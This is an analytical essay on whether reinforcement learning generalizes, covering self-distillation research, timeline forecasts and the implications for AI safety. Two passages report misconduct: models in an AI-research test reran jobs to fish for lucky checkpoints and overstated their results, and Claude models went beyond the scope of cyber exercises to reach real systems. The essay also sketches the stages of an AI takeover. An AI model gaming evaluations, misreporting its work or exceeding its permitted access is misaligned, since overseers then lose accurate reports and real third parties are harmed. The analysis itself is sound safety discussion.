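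SDPO also helped on very hard problems, which the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. By updating its weights after each failure, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as it needed when retrying without updates. Ordinary RL would have taught the model nothing until its first success.

### Whether the gains carry over

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the main programming result and makes it look much weaker. The original experiment tested the model on the same problems it had trained on, holding back only some of the tests for each program. Adhinarta and colleagues held back half of the problems. After 200 steps, SDPO had raised the 8-billion-weight model's score on unseen tests for the training problems by 18.4 points, but lowered its score on new problems by 2.5 points. Ordinary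 RL raised the score on new problems by 3.7 points. For a model called Olmo, SDPO lowered the score on new problems by 9.9 points, while ordinary RL raised it by 2.6.

They also trained the Qwen model on one subject at a time and tested it on four others. The last two columns of the table give the average change in those four subjects, in percentage points.

| Training subject | Score before | After SDPO | After ordinary RL | Other subjects, SDPO | Other subjects, ordinary RL |
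|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

SDPO, a method designed to get more out of each attempt, appears to have made RL narrower. After training in chemistry with SDPO, the model's score in tool use fell from 57.9% to 30.6%. Ordinary RL did far less damage, but its gains in other subjects were tiny, similar to the average transfer that Xi and colleagues found.

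One likely cause is that the teacher has seen the answer. It therefore doesn't hesitate or reconsider, and a student trained to match it learns to sound equally sure without having the same information. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that self-distillation tends to make answers shorter and more confident. Hübotter and colleagues had counted the shorter answers as an advantage, since ordinary RL can teach a model to pad its answers with "Wait" and "Hmm". But expressing doubt seems largely redundant only on familiar, repetitive tasks, and becomes more important as tasks grow more varied. This resembles Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game, in which an agent that knew all the training pictures never learned what to do after a wrong guess.

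The extra context may also matter less than people assumed. In a related method for mathematics, Adhinarta and colleagues found that showing the teacher a reference solution barely changed its predictions. Most of the benefit came from running the teacher, but not the student, in a mode that reasons at length, so the student was mainly learning the longer style. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, likewise found improvements only under narrow conditions. Under other conditions, the models' answers got longer without getting better, or their performance declined or collapsed.

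These experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, and Hübotter and colleagues' results suggest that larger models make better teachers. The failures also involved teachers that were given a solution to, or feedback on, a single problem. A teacher that had spent a week on a project would have different information, such as how the parts of a system fit together, and its student might be less likely to learn only to sound confident.

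### Learning after release

Patel is interested in that second use of self-distillation. After a long session with a user, the model with the whole session in its context would serve as the teacher, and the model without it would learn to make the same predictions. Nobody would have to define a reward. A thumbs-up from the user at the end of the week might be enough to decide whether the session was worth learning from. One technical problem Patel notes is that once the student makes a mistake, the teacher has to give feedback on steps it would never have taken. A proposed fix is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

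Such a method is needed because one user provides so little data. A week in an office may give a person plenty to learn from, but ordinary weight updates need far more examples, which is why Cursor's model learns the same thing from all its users. A company can't pool everything, because much of what a worker learns applies only to one employer, and an update that suits one user can make the model worse for another. In Hübotter and colleagues' Python example, the user who said "Don't include n" wanted a function that stopped short of n, but the next person to ask for the numbers from 1 to n will probably want n included.

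A company could keep all of a worker's experience in the context instead of updating the weights, but this would take a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, about 35 million times as much as its weights store per token of training text. If an agent handled a million tokens a day, six months of working days would fill about 38 terabytes for a single user. Developers can compress this data, but Patel argues that compressing experience into the weights has the further benefit of forcing a learner to keep general lessons and drop the details.

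Updating the weights brings back the risk of forgetting. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment, SDPO lowered the average score on unrelated benchmarks from 43.5 to 42.4, a smaller drop than ordinary RL caused. One drop of this size hardly matters, but a model that learned on the job would update its weights repeatedly. If each lesson removed 1% of its remaining skill in some other area, it would have about 37% of that skill left after 100 lessons.

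Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested whether self-distillation can prevent this. (Shenfeld also led the earlier comparison of forgetting in RL and supervised training.) Their teacher sees an expert's demonstration of each task. On a test of choosing the right software tool, their 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% with a demonstration in view, so the model with the demonstration could teach the model without it. They then trained one model on three skills in turn. It kept each skill as it learned the next when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

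This is the most direct evidence that a language model can accumulate skills through changes to its weights. However, it covers only three skills, each with a set of expert demonstrations, while a job involves hundreds of small, undocumented lessons. The result is also hard to reconcile with the large losses in other subjects that Adhinarta and colleagues measured. The results may differ partly because the two methods give their teachers different context. Davion and Rui (2026) compared demonstrations, feedback and rephrasings as context for the teacher in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. How far the model's predictions for each token drifted depended about five times as much on the type of context as on who or what wrote it.

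Self-distillation may not be the best method for this purpose either. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that "grafting", which merges in updates learned from data collected in advance, gives better results on both new and old tasks. In one setting, where models learned from their own successes on hard problems or from hints, grafting roughly doubled performance on the new tasks and improved it on the old ones. If that holds up, companies could use logs of past work without having the model attempt everything again. Other researchers are already trying to train models on such logs. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes one system that extracts reusable lessons from an agent's experience, trains them into the weights, and repeats the cycle with the updated agent.

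Rich Sutton, one of the founders of RL, thinks the whole approach needs rebuilding. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation that needs constant updating. On this view, a model that stops learning on release will go wrong no matter how many environments it trained in. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake".

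Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network so that the network can keep learning. But a network that can keep learning new things may still forget old ones. The big world hypothesis is a good reason to want continual learning, but we can't infer from it how soon anyone will achieve it. Even if the hypothesis is true, a large, fixed model could still do a great deal of harm with an imperfect picture of the world.

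Lambert thinks true continual learning in language models depends on an unpredictable scientific breakthrough, and he isn't sure he wants it. A powerful system that kept adapting to each user on a company's behalf would remind him of TikTok's feed, but with a much more intimate source of information. He suggests that letting a chatbot look up past conversations could provide much of the benefit without changing its weights. Patel doubts that written notes are enough for acquiring skills. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and write advice for the next, who has also never played.

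### Practice in a simulator of its own

If real experience is scarce, a model could get more practice from it through what Patel calls "dreaming". The model would build a simulation of the work it had been doing, try different strategies in it and reinforce the ones that succeeded. The user would pay for a lot of computation but wouldn't have to supply more data.

Patel's precedent is EfficientZero, a system that plays Atari games. He says that if EfficientZero and a person each had two hours with a game new to both, EfficientZero would probably win. It can do this because, for every step it takes in the real game, it simulates dozens of continuations in a model of the game that it has learned. Whether it learns from less experience than a person therefore depends on whether the simulated play counts as experience.

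An Atari game has a small screen, few possible moves and fixed rules, so a network can learn to predict it accurately in two hours. Work among people is much harder to predict, and errors accumulate. Even on software tasks, which are more orderly, the agent in the *Qwen-AgentWorld* experiments predicted the results of its actions correctly only about 78% of the time after special training. If a simulator had that accuracy at every step and its errors were independent, it would get ten steps in a row right less than 10% of the time. RL also tends to find and exploit any mistake that leads to a high reward, so a model could learn behavior that works only in the simulation.

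For software, a model can reduce this problem by writing a program that imitates the application. The program's rules then stay the same throughout training. This would help much less with negotiations or elections, where the hard part is simulating how other people will respond. Patel himself calls dreaming much more speculative than self-distillation.

### Whether AI could find the missing method

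Human researchers came up with all these ideas, but a common reply to sceptics is that AI systems will soon do this research themselves. RL would then need to produce only one specialized skill, AI research, and systems with that skill could invent a more general way of learning. AI research suits RL better than most work does, because an experiment on a small model produces a score and a company can repeat it many times.

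Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test of this by Epoch AI. The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a method that people had recently published and that neither model had seen.

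By a generous measure, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for this and excluding gains that came from breaking the task's terms. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also wrote reports that overstated how new and effective their methods were.

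The training data of two newer models probably included information about SDPO. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory without mentioning it. The other, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO but stopped after some bad results. Neither matched the original paper's score. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are still obstacles, though they add that recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier.

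This test is demanding, but it covers only one invention, SDPO, and the result is hard to interpret because Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage in programming disappears on new problems. An AI researcher that cared about performance on new problems might have tried something like SDPO and sensibly rejected it. The models' failure to find any useful method of their own is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

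Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, obtained a much better result on a narrower part of research. The test fixes the problem, and the model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent writes the code. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the experimental computation and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval for its computational efficiency advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times. Since December 2025, this efficiency has been doubling about every three months for the leading models, though their final scores show no such acceleration.

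The two results are compatible because TasteVal starts from a problem that someone has already chosen, while Epoch AI's models had to decide what was worth trying. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues that agents have done well mainly on research tasks where success is easy to verify. But AI doesn't have to automate all of research to bring a remedy closer. If people supply ideas such as self-distillation or grafting and models test hundreds of variations cheaply, the search could go much faster than with people alone.

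### Patel's dilemma

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees the companies' heavy spending on environments as evidence of what they expect. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them every program in advance, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use before they start work.

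Patel considers the reply that companies need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the rest. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people have worked on for decades without success. He also points out that an AI researcher does not need to make a consultant's slides, so the companies must expect to need such training for other reasons. One obvious reason is to earn money from the skill now.

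Another reply is that it's more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel agrees about web browsers and other common tools, but thinks that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He recalls a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel thinks this misses the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently. In his view, people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each such task.

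If practice in thousands of environments teaches a model how to learn, then training in advance and learning on the job may be two stages of one process, rather than the alternatives presented in the dilemma. AdA, a small example, could work out the rules of an unfamiliar world in a few minutes, but only because it had trained in billions of others. Patel himself moves towards this view in his 2026 essay. He credits RL with producing agents that can orient themselves in an unfamiliar problem and recover when they get stuck, which makes them competent enough to gain real experience.

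Some evidence now suggests that models are getting better at learning from practice. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens. Earlier models didn't improve with repetition. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Broad RL may have caused this, but better pre-training or better handling of long contexts may have too.

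Learning from ten rounds of a card game with fixed rules is still much easier than learning from a year in a company, and the result gives no evidence that the models keep what they learned once the notes and context are gone. But if broad training does produce the ability to learn, buying environments makes sense even for a company that expects models to learn on the job soon, so Patel's inference from the companies' spending would fail. Better signs than spending would be how well new models handle software that no developer has copied for training, and whether companies eventually find they can stop buying copies.

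## Forecasts that rest on the difficulty, and how they have fared

Anyone who thinks the difficulty of RL will delay dangerous AI needs a way to estimate the delay. A few forecasters have calculated a number of years from the cost of training, and others have given a date with their reasons. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Effective horizon length

The best-known calculation is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute a developer would need to train transformative AI (TAI), a system that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her formula, in simpler notation, is

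training compute = F × H × N

F is the compute the model uses in one subjective second, which is what would be a second for a person. N is the number of lessons it needs, which grows with the number of weights. H is the effective horizon length, the length of each lesson in subjective seconds. This is roughly how long the model has to act before the result shows whether it is improving. H might be about a second for predicting text, but it could be 30 million seconds for work whose results appear only after a year. The formula multiplies the three, so lessons that last ten times as long require ten times as much compute.

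Cotra works through the case of a model that can learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumes lessons of one hour (H = 3,600) and a model with about 3 billion weights that uses 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. Her rule for the number of lessons gives

N = 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰

The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or $200 million at the prices she assumed. (Her printed calculation uses 10¹¹ as the number of weights, but her total fits 3 billion.) With lessons of one second, the same training would have cost about $60,000.

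Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible for a transformative system, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the compute needed to train one ranged from 10³¹ operations with short horizons to 10³⁸ with long ones.

Cotra's argument for long lessons starts from the inefficiency of training. DeepMind's AlphaStar played 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. A transformative system would have to learn unfamiliar work about as efficiently as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that learns so well. She expected training to produce such a learner, as evolution did. But evolution took a generation, often months or years, to test whether one animal learned better than another, and training might need lessons of similar length.

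She also gave reasons why much shorter lessons might be enough. People can reward behaviour that looks promising without waiting for the final result. A model can reach a long decision through many short steps of reasoning, as reasoning models now do. Skills learned on short problems may extend to long ones. And the part of a skill that needs long lessons may be simple. If 99.9% of what a model must learn has a horizon of one step, and the rest has a horizon of 10,000 steps, the average is about 11 steps. OpenAI's program for Dota 2 played very well with a horizon of about two minutes, though a match lasts about twenty, because its skill in fast fights made up for mediocre strategy.

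*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses a later study of this multiplier in Procgen, Dota 2 and a toy task based on images of handwritten digits. According to the discussion, the study's results should raise or lower a forecast depending on what the forecaster already assumed.

### From compute to years

Suppose a difficulty multiplies the compute a developer needs by k, while effective compute grows g-fold every year. Effective compute counts both larger training runs and better algorithms, so five times as much compute used five times as efficiently is a 25-fold increase. After t years the developer has gᵗ times as much as before, and can cover the extra cost once gᵗ = k. Solving for t gives

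delay = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

Setting k = 10,000 has some basis in what sceptics have said. Adam Gleave, then a PhD student at Berkeley, thought it "somewhat plausible" that existing algorithms would do much better at transfer and at learning from less data with 10,000 times the compute (AI Impacts interview, *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, August 2019). The table's last column uses ten million, the full range of Cotra's estimates.

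| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Delay if k = 10,000 | Delay if k = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 10-fold | 4.0 years | 7.0 years |
| 3.6-fold | 7.2 years | 12.6 years |
| 2-fold | 13.3 years | 23.3 years |

A difficulty that makes training take 10,000 times as much effective compute delays the danger by about four years if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, as it has recently. If it grows tenfold a year for two years and then only doubles each year, the developer gains a factor of 100 in the first two years and needs another 6.6 years for the rest, so the delay is 8.6 years. Growth could slow down like this. In a June 2025 essay on Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year and couldn't keep doing so past 2030, whether the limit was chips, power or money. He concluded that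 AGI would probably come this decade or else take much longer, because the chance of it arriving in any given year would drop sharply.

Cotra's own forecast shows how much depends on g. She expected AGI around the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Spending and chip prices went roughly as she predicted. Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which about tripled each year, while she had expected it to grow by about 30%. She had based that number largely on a study of image recognition, and had warned that she'd spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. In 2020, effective compute still had to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.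 In a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, correcting the growth rates moves the predicted date of AGI from 2043 to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten also found that the choice of horizon length made little difference to the forecast. That is true only of Cotra's average, because she gave weight to both very short and very long horizons and their effects roughly cancel out. Someone who was sure that the horizon had to be years long would have forecast a date more than a decade later than someone who was sure that seconds were enough.

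Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes more compute can overcome the difficulty. Cotra notes that lessons lasting years would have to run much faster than real time, with people involved in only a tiny fraction of them. That is possible in a simulator but not in a courtroom. If a model needed 1,000 sequential updates, each of which had to wait for a three-month project to finish, training would take 250 years no matter how many chips the company had. But a better method can reduce k, as all of Cotra's reasons for expecting shorter lessons would. A forecaster who converts today's inefficiency directly into years is assuming that nobody will find such a method.

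### What the sceptics predicted

Gleave gave no date for AGI, but he put 10–20% on it coming from small variations on the methods of 2019, and about 50% on it coming from something radically different. He listed several obstacles: memory, transfer, carrying skills from simulation into the real world, and the huge amounts of data needed for training. He thought each would require a good deal of research, and he couldn't see one simple trick that would solve them all.

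In his June 2025 essay, Patel made two forecasts at even odds. By 2028, AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. By 2032, it would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. Two researchers at Anthropic had told him to expect the tax agent by the end of 2026. He doubted this partly because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. He also pointed out that it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, even though the idea of rewarding correct answers looks simple in hindsight.

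In a reply to the essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his date for both of Patel's milestones. He expected AI that programs better than any person to arrive early that year and speed up research so much that innovations that had seemed due in 2032 would come within months. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research agreed with Patel that dramatic change would come around 2032, but disagreed about why. He thought current models differed from people in degree, being worse at checking their own work and learning less from each experience. He expected that AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. If so, the difficulty that Patel stressed might not delay the automation of AI research, which is the most consequential step.

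At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought a big increase in RL might bring a sudden jump, with models completing software tasks of about eight hours by the summer. GPT-5 came out in August with a horizon of little more than two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected horizons to double every 170 days or so, which would bring them to two weeks around the start of 2028. He also said that returns from RL might diminish for any given base model.

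Ord, writing a few months later, expected one or two more jumps in reasoning after GPT-5 before the gains that RL could bring with little compute ran out. In December 2025 Patel cited Ord's estimate to support his own caution. He now expected AGI within a decade or two, and guessed that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. By 2030, he thought, AI models would bring in hundreds of billions of dollars but would not have automated all knowledge work.

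### What happened by the end of 2026

Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

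| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

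Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the first two measures, but his forecasts were still far too low. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution its AI had found to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

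Forecasts over shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts for the end of that year with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were too low on the computer-use test OSWorld (60% against 72.6%) and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd thinks many of his early forecasts were too slow because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he guessed a rate about halfway between the old and new ones.

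These results are strong evidence against the prediction that AI in general would slow down. They are much weaker evidence on whether RL is narrow, because nearly all the tests are in mathematics and programming, where RL works best. The sceptics have so far been right that the wider economy would change slowly. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

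Greenblatt's forecast of a 170-day doubling time was too slow. At that rate, starting from GPT-5, time horizons would have reached a 40-hour working week in July 2027. The Information's report puts GPT-6 Astra at about that level in 2026, most of a year early, although measurements of horizons this long are very uncertain. A reader's objection to his post looks good in hindsight: GPT-5 might be a poor guide, since OpenAI may have wanted a cheap model more than an impressive one. Greenblatt's probabilities for 2029 and 2033 can't be scored yet, but he lowered them partly because he hadn't seen fast progress, which then arrived within months.

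Patel's record is mixed. His revenue forecast was much too cautious. OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to pass $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, according to the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* This matters because Patel had used low revenue as his main evidence that models were less useful than they looked. The dates he gave for AI doing taxes and learning on the job have not yet arrived. The Anthropic researchers expected the tax agent by the end of this month. The best evidence on such work is from July, when Wiblin reported on a new test called AA-Briefcase, in which models sort through thousands of messy files to do work that would take a person a month. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, got everything right in about 3% of tasks.

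Wiblin also describes two businesses that the company Andon Labs had AI agents manage. A café in Stockholm sold about $10,000 of coffee and pastries in its first two months, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The agent obtained permits and hired two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs that couldn't be cooked in the café's kitchen. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months, mostly because of rent. These cases are weak evidence about what AI can do now, because many new cafés run by people also fail and stronger models have come out since. But they are more relevant to the kind of competence in dispute than another mathematics score would be.

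Nobody can score Gleave's probabilities until someone builds AGI, and even then people could disagree about whether a language model trained with RL is a small variation on the methods of 2019. Some of the obstacles he listed have held up better than others. Pre-training on text, a fairly simple trick, helped with several of them at once, which he hadn't expected. But in the same interview he suggested that powerful learning from unlabelled data might give AI systems human concepts and make them easier to align.

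Ord's forecast is the hardest to judge because he predicted the end of cheap gains from RL, and the companies don't publish how much they spend on it. Models have clearly improved since GPT-5, by more than most people would call one or two small steps, but he could still be right about RL if something else drove that progress.

### How much of the progress came from RL

Todd predicted in early 2025 that pre-training, RL, longer reasoning and better software for agents would all keep working until 2028, and he thinks they have so far. His figures don't separate their effects. Claude Opus 4.5 made programming agents reliable enough for everyday use at the end of 2025, and Wiblin gives RL much of the credit. As far as he could tell, there had been no progress on continual learning or the other supposedly missing pieces, and more compute, data and RL had just reduced the chance of a mistake at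 each step until long tasks became possible.

The next jump apparently had a different cause. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview delivered about six months' worth of progress in three months, by the company's own index. Wiblin thinks the main reason was a new and much larger pre-training run, with a model rumoured to be five times the size of its predecessors. Progress returned to its earlier pace over the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. Two data points are too few to be conclusive, but they fit a one-time gain from a larger base model better than a lasting acceleration.

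Some of what looks like RL's contribution may also belong to the stage before it. In September 2026, Patel (2026) interviewed Beren Millidge of the model developer Zyphra and two others for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to a Chinese news report on the conversation (张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*), Millidge estimated that mid-training on synthetic examples of reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final level, and RL the rest. If an earlier model learned through RL to write those examples, RL contributed more than this split suggests, because part of the 80% depends on the earlier model's RL training.

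Several forecasters treated a limit on RL as if it were a limit on AI. The high cost of RL would slow progress if base models stayed the same and spending more on RL were the only way to improve them. But in 2026 base models and algorithms improved too, and an estimate of RL's cost doesn't account for either. Similarly, Cotra's cautious assumptions about long training episodes mattered less than her mistake about how fast algorithms would improve.

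The cost of longer reasoning has also been less of an obstacle to progress than Ord and others expected. Wiblin argued in January 2026 that AI was on its way to costing more than human labour for the same work, but he had largely withdrawn this by July. A Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks found that a successful AI run cost about 3% of what a person would, and that this share stayed roughly constant as the tasks got longer. This is a single analysis of one set of tasks, nearly all of them in software.

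### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Patel asked his three guests for the most likely technical reason that the world might not have superintelligence by 2036. Millidge answered, much as the sceptics do, that AI might become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment and still not generalize to the real world. He thought this unlikely, because "we do actually see this kind of generalization even from RL in practice already". Schulman expected models' weakest abilities, such as judgment and checking their own work, to keep holding them back. O'Neill compared AI to Moore's law, whose smooth curve depended on a series of separate inventions, and wasn't sure that current models could find the next one.

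The guests' dates, as 张 reports them, are these:

| | Remote worker who can handle a month-long project | AI researchers ten times as productive | AI better than top experts at all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman | About 1 year, with uneven abilities | 2 years | 3–4 years |
| Millidge | 3 years | 2 years | About 5 years |
| O'Neill | 1 year, or 2 if it must use a browser | 5–10 years | 5–10 years |

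The report contradicts itself on O'Neill's answer about research, because it also says all three found a tenfold gain within two years credible. His extra year for browsers is a small example of a delay caused by tasks that are hard to practise.

Schulman and O'Neill disagree mainly about how hard AI research is to automate compared with other work. Schulman thinks it is relatively easy for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics. O'Neill thinks automating it is practically the same as building superintelligence, because so much work depends on continual learning and on combining information over very long periods. Millidge adds that progress will come later in the many fields that AI could learn but that nobody has used the compute to teach it.

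In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, and that AI will automate much of pre-training research in two or three. He doesn't expect this to make models dramatically different in kind, or to give them economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and code. He also doesn't think RL is close to its limits. Researchers tell him that many of the environments their companies buy are bad, yet the leading labs still get a clear return on the money, and he thinks the quality can be fixed.

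The AI Futures team, which includes Kokotajlo, still makes some of the faster forecasts. Its scenario *AI 2027* described a very rapid path to superintelligence, and Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed it depicted, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. If that pace continued, an event the scenario placed three years after its start would happen after 3.3 to 4.3 years. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

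Wiblin moved his dates forward by about a year over the first half of 2026. He would be shocked if AI fully automated AI research in 2026, could imagine it in 2027 and finds it plausible in 2028, but still sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. A main reason he keeps the later dates open is that nobody outside the companies knows how much RL on checkable tasks improves work that can't be checked. He thinks that if it helps a lot, more of the same training might be enough by itself, but if it helps only a little, models could become superhuman programmers and remain mediocre at running a small business or directing a research programme.

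## Whether slower generality gives more time for safety

According to the four-step argument, AI that can cause a catastrophe on its own will arrive later if the sceptics are right and RL keeps improving performance only on the tasks that developers train on. Whether this delay happens depends on which abilities a dangerous system needs, where it could get them and what people do in the meantime.

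### The case for a delay

To take control from people on its own, an AI system would have to get copies of itself running on computers its developer doesn't control, pay for those computers, evade or outlast the people trying to shut it down, and persuade or hire others to do physical work. These stages require different skills, and the plan fails if any stage fails.

Suppose a task has five stages, and a system succeeds at each stage 90% of the time if it has trained on that kind of work and 10% of the time if it hasn't. It would complete the task 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if its training covered all five stages, but only 0.08% of the time (0.9² × 0.1³) if its training covered two. These numbers are invented, and a real system could retry some stages, but missing skills would still greatly reduce its chance of success.

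A takeover is also about as hard to practise repeatedly as a task can be, because nobody can reset the world and the people under attack would change their defences after the first attempt. Companies build environments that resemble parts of the task, such as breaking into a copied computer network, but they have no commercial reason to build one for the whole task. Even DeepMind's XLand agent, despite its varied training, couldn't lure another player onto a particular floor until it practised doing so.

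Slow progress from one domain to the next would also give warning. If models became good at breaking into computers years before they became good at persuasion or logistics, people could strengthen security first and prepare for the rest. Early failures would tend to be partial and visible. If a system could break into a server but not hide the break-in, people would notice the problem while it was still small.

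The warning's usefulness depends on which skills come first. Programming, experiments in AI research and computer intrusion suit RL much better than negotiation or running a business do. Narrow RL would therefore delay some dangerous skills far less than it would delay the skills that most ordinary jobs require.

### Danger without generality

An AI system that was good only at AI research could cause danger indirectly by finding a method that makes its successors general. RL would then stay narrow only until the system found that method, though tests of whether models can do such research have given mixed results. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, treats the surprising failures of today's models as roughly tolerable because companies have learned to observe and work on them. It argues that developers need better alignment techniques (ways to make AI systems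 do what people intend) before AI systems start building large parts of their successors.

The evidence is more direct for computer intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organizations.

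Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. All four happened in exercises built by one outside partner. The partner's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from RL training, and found no other case as serious. Such behaviour is evidently rare overall, though it occurred in a fifth of the runs in AISI's test.

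Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The models may have interpreted signs of a real internet connection in ways that let them keep concluding that they were in a simulation, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. They were also reckless enough to take harmful actions to solve a narrow exercise. The design of the tests contributed too, as when one exercise gave its fictional target the same name as a real website. Anthropic also warns that agents often look for a workaround when a task has no solution, which makes them more likely to leave the permitted area.

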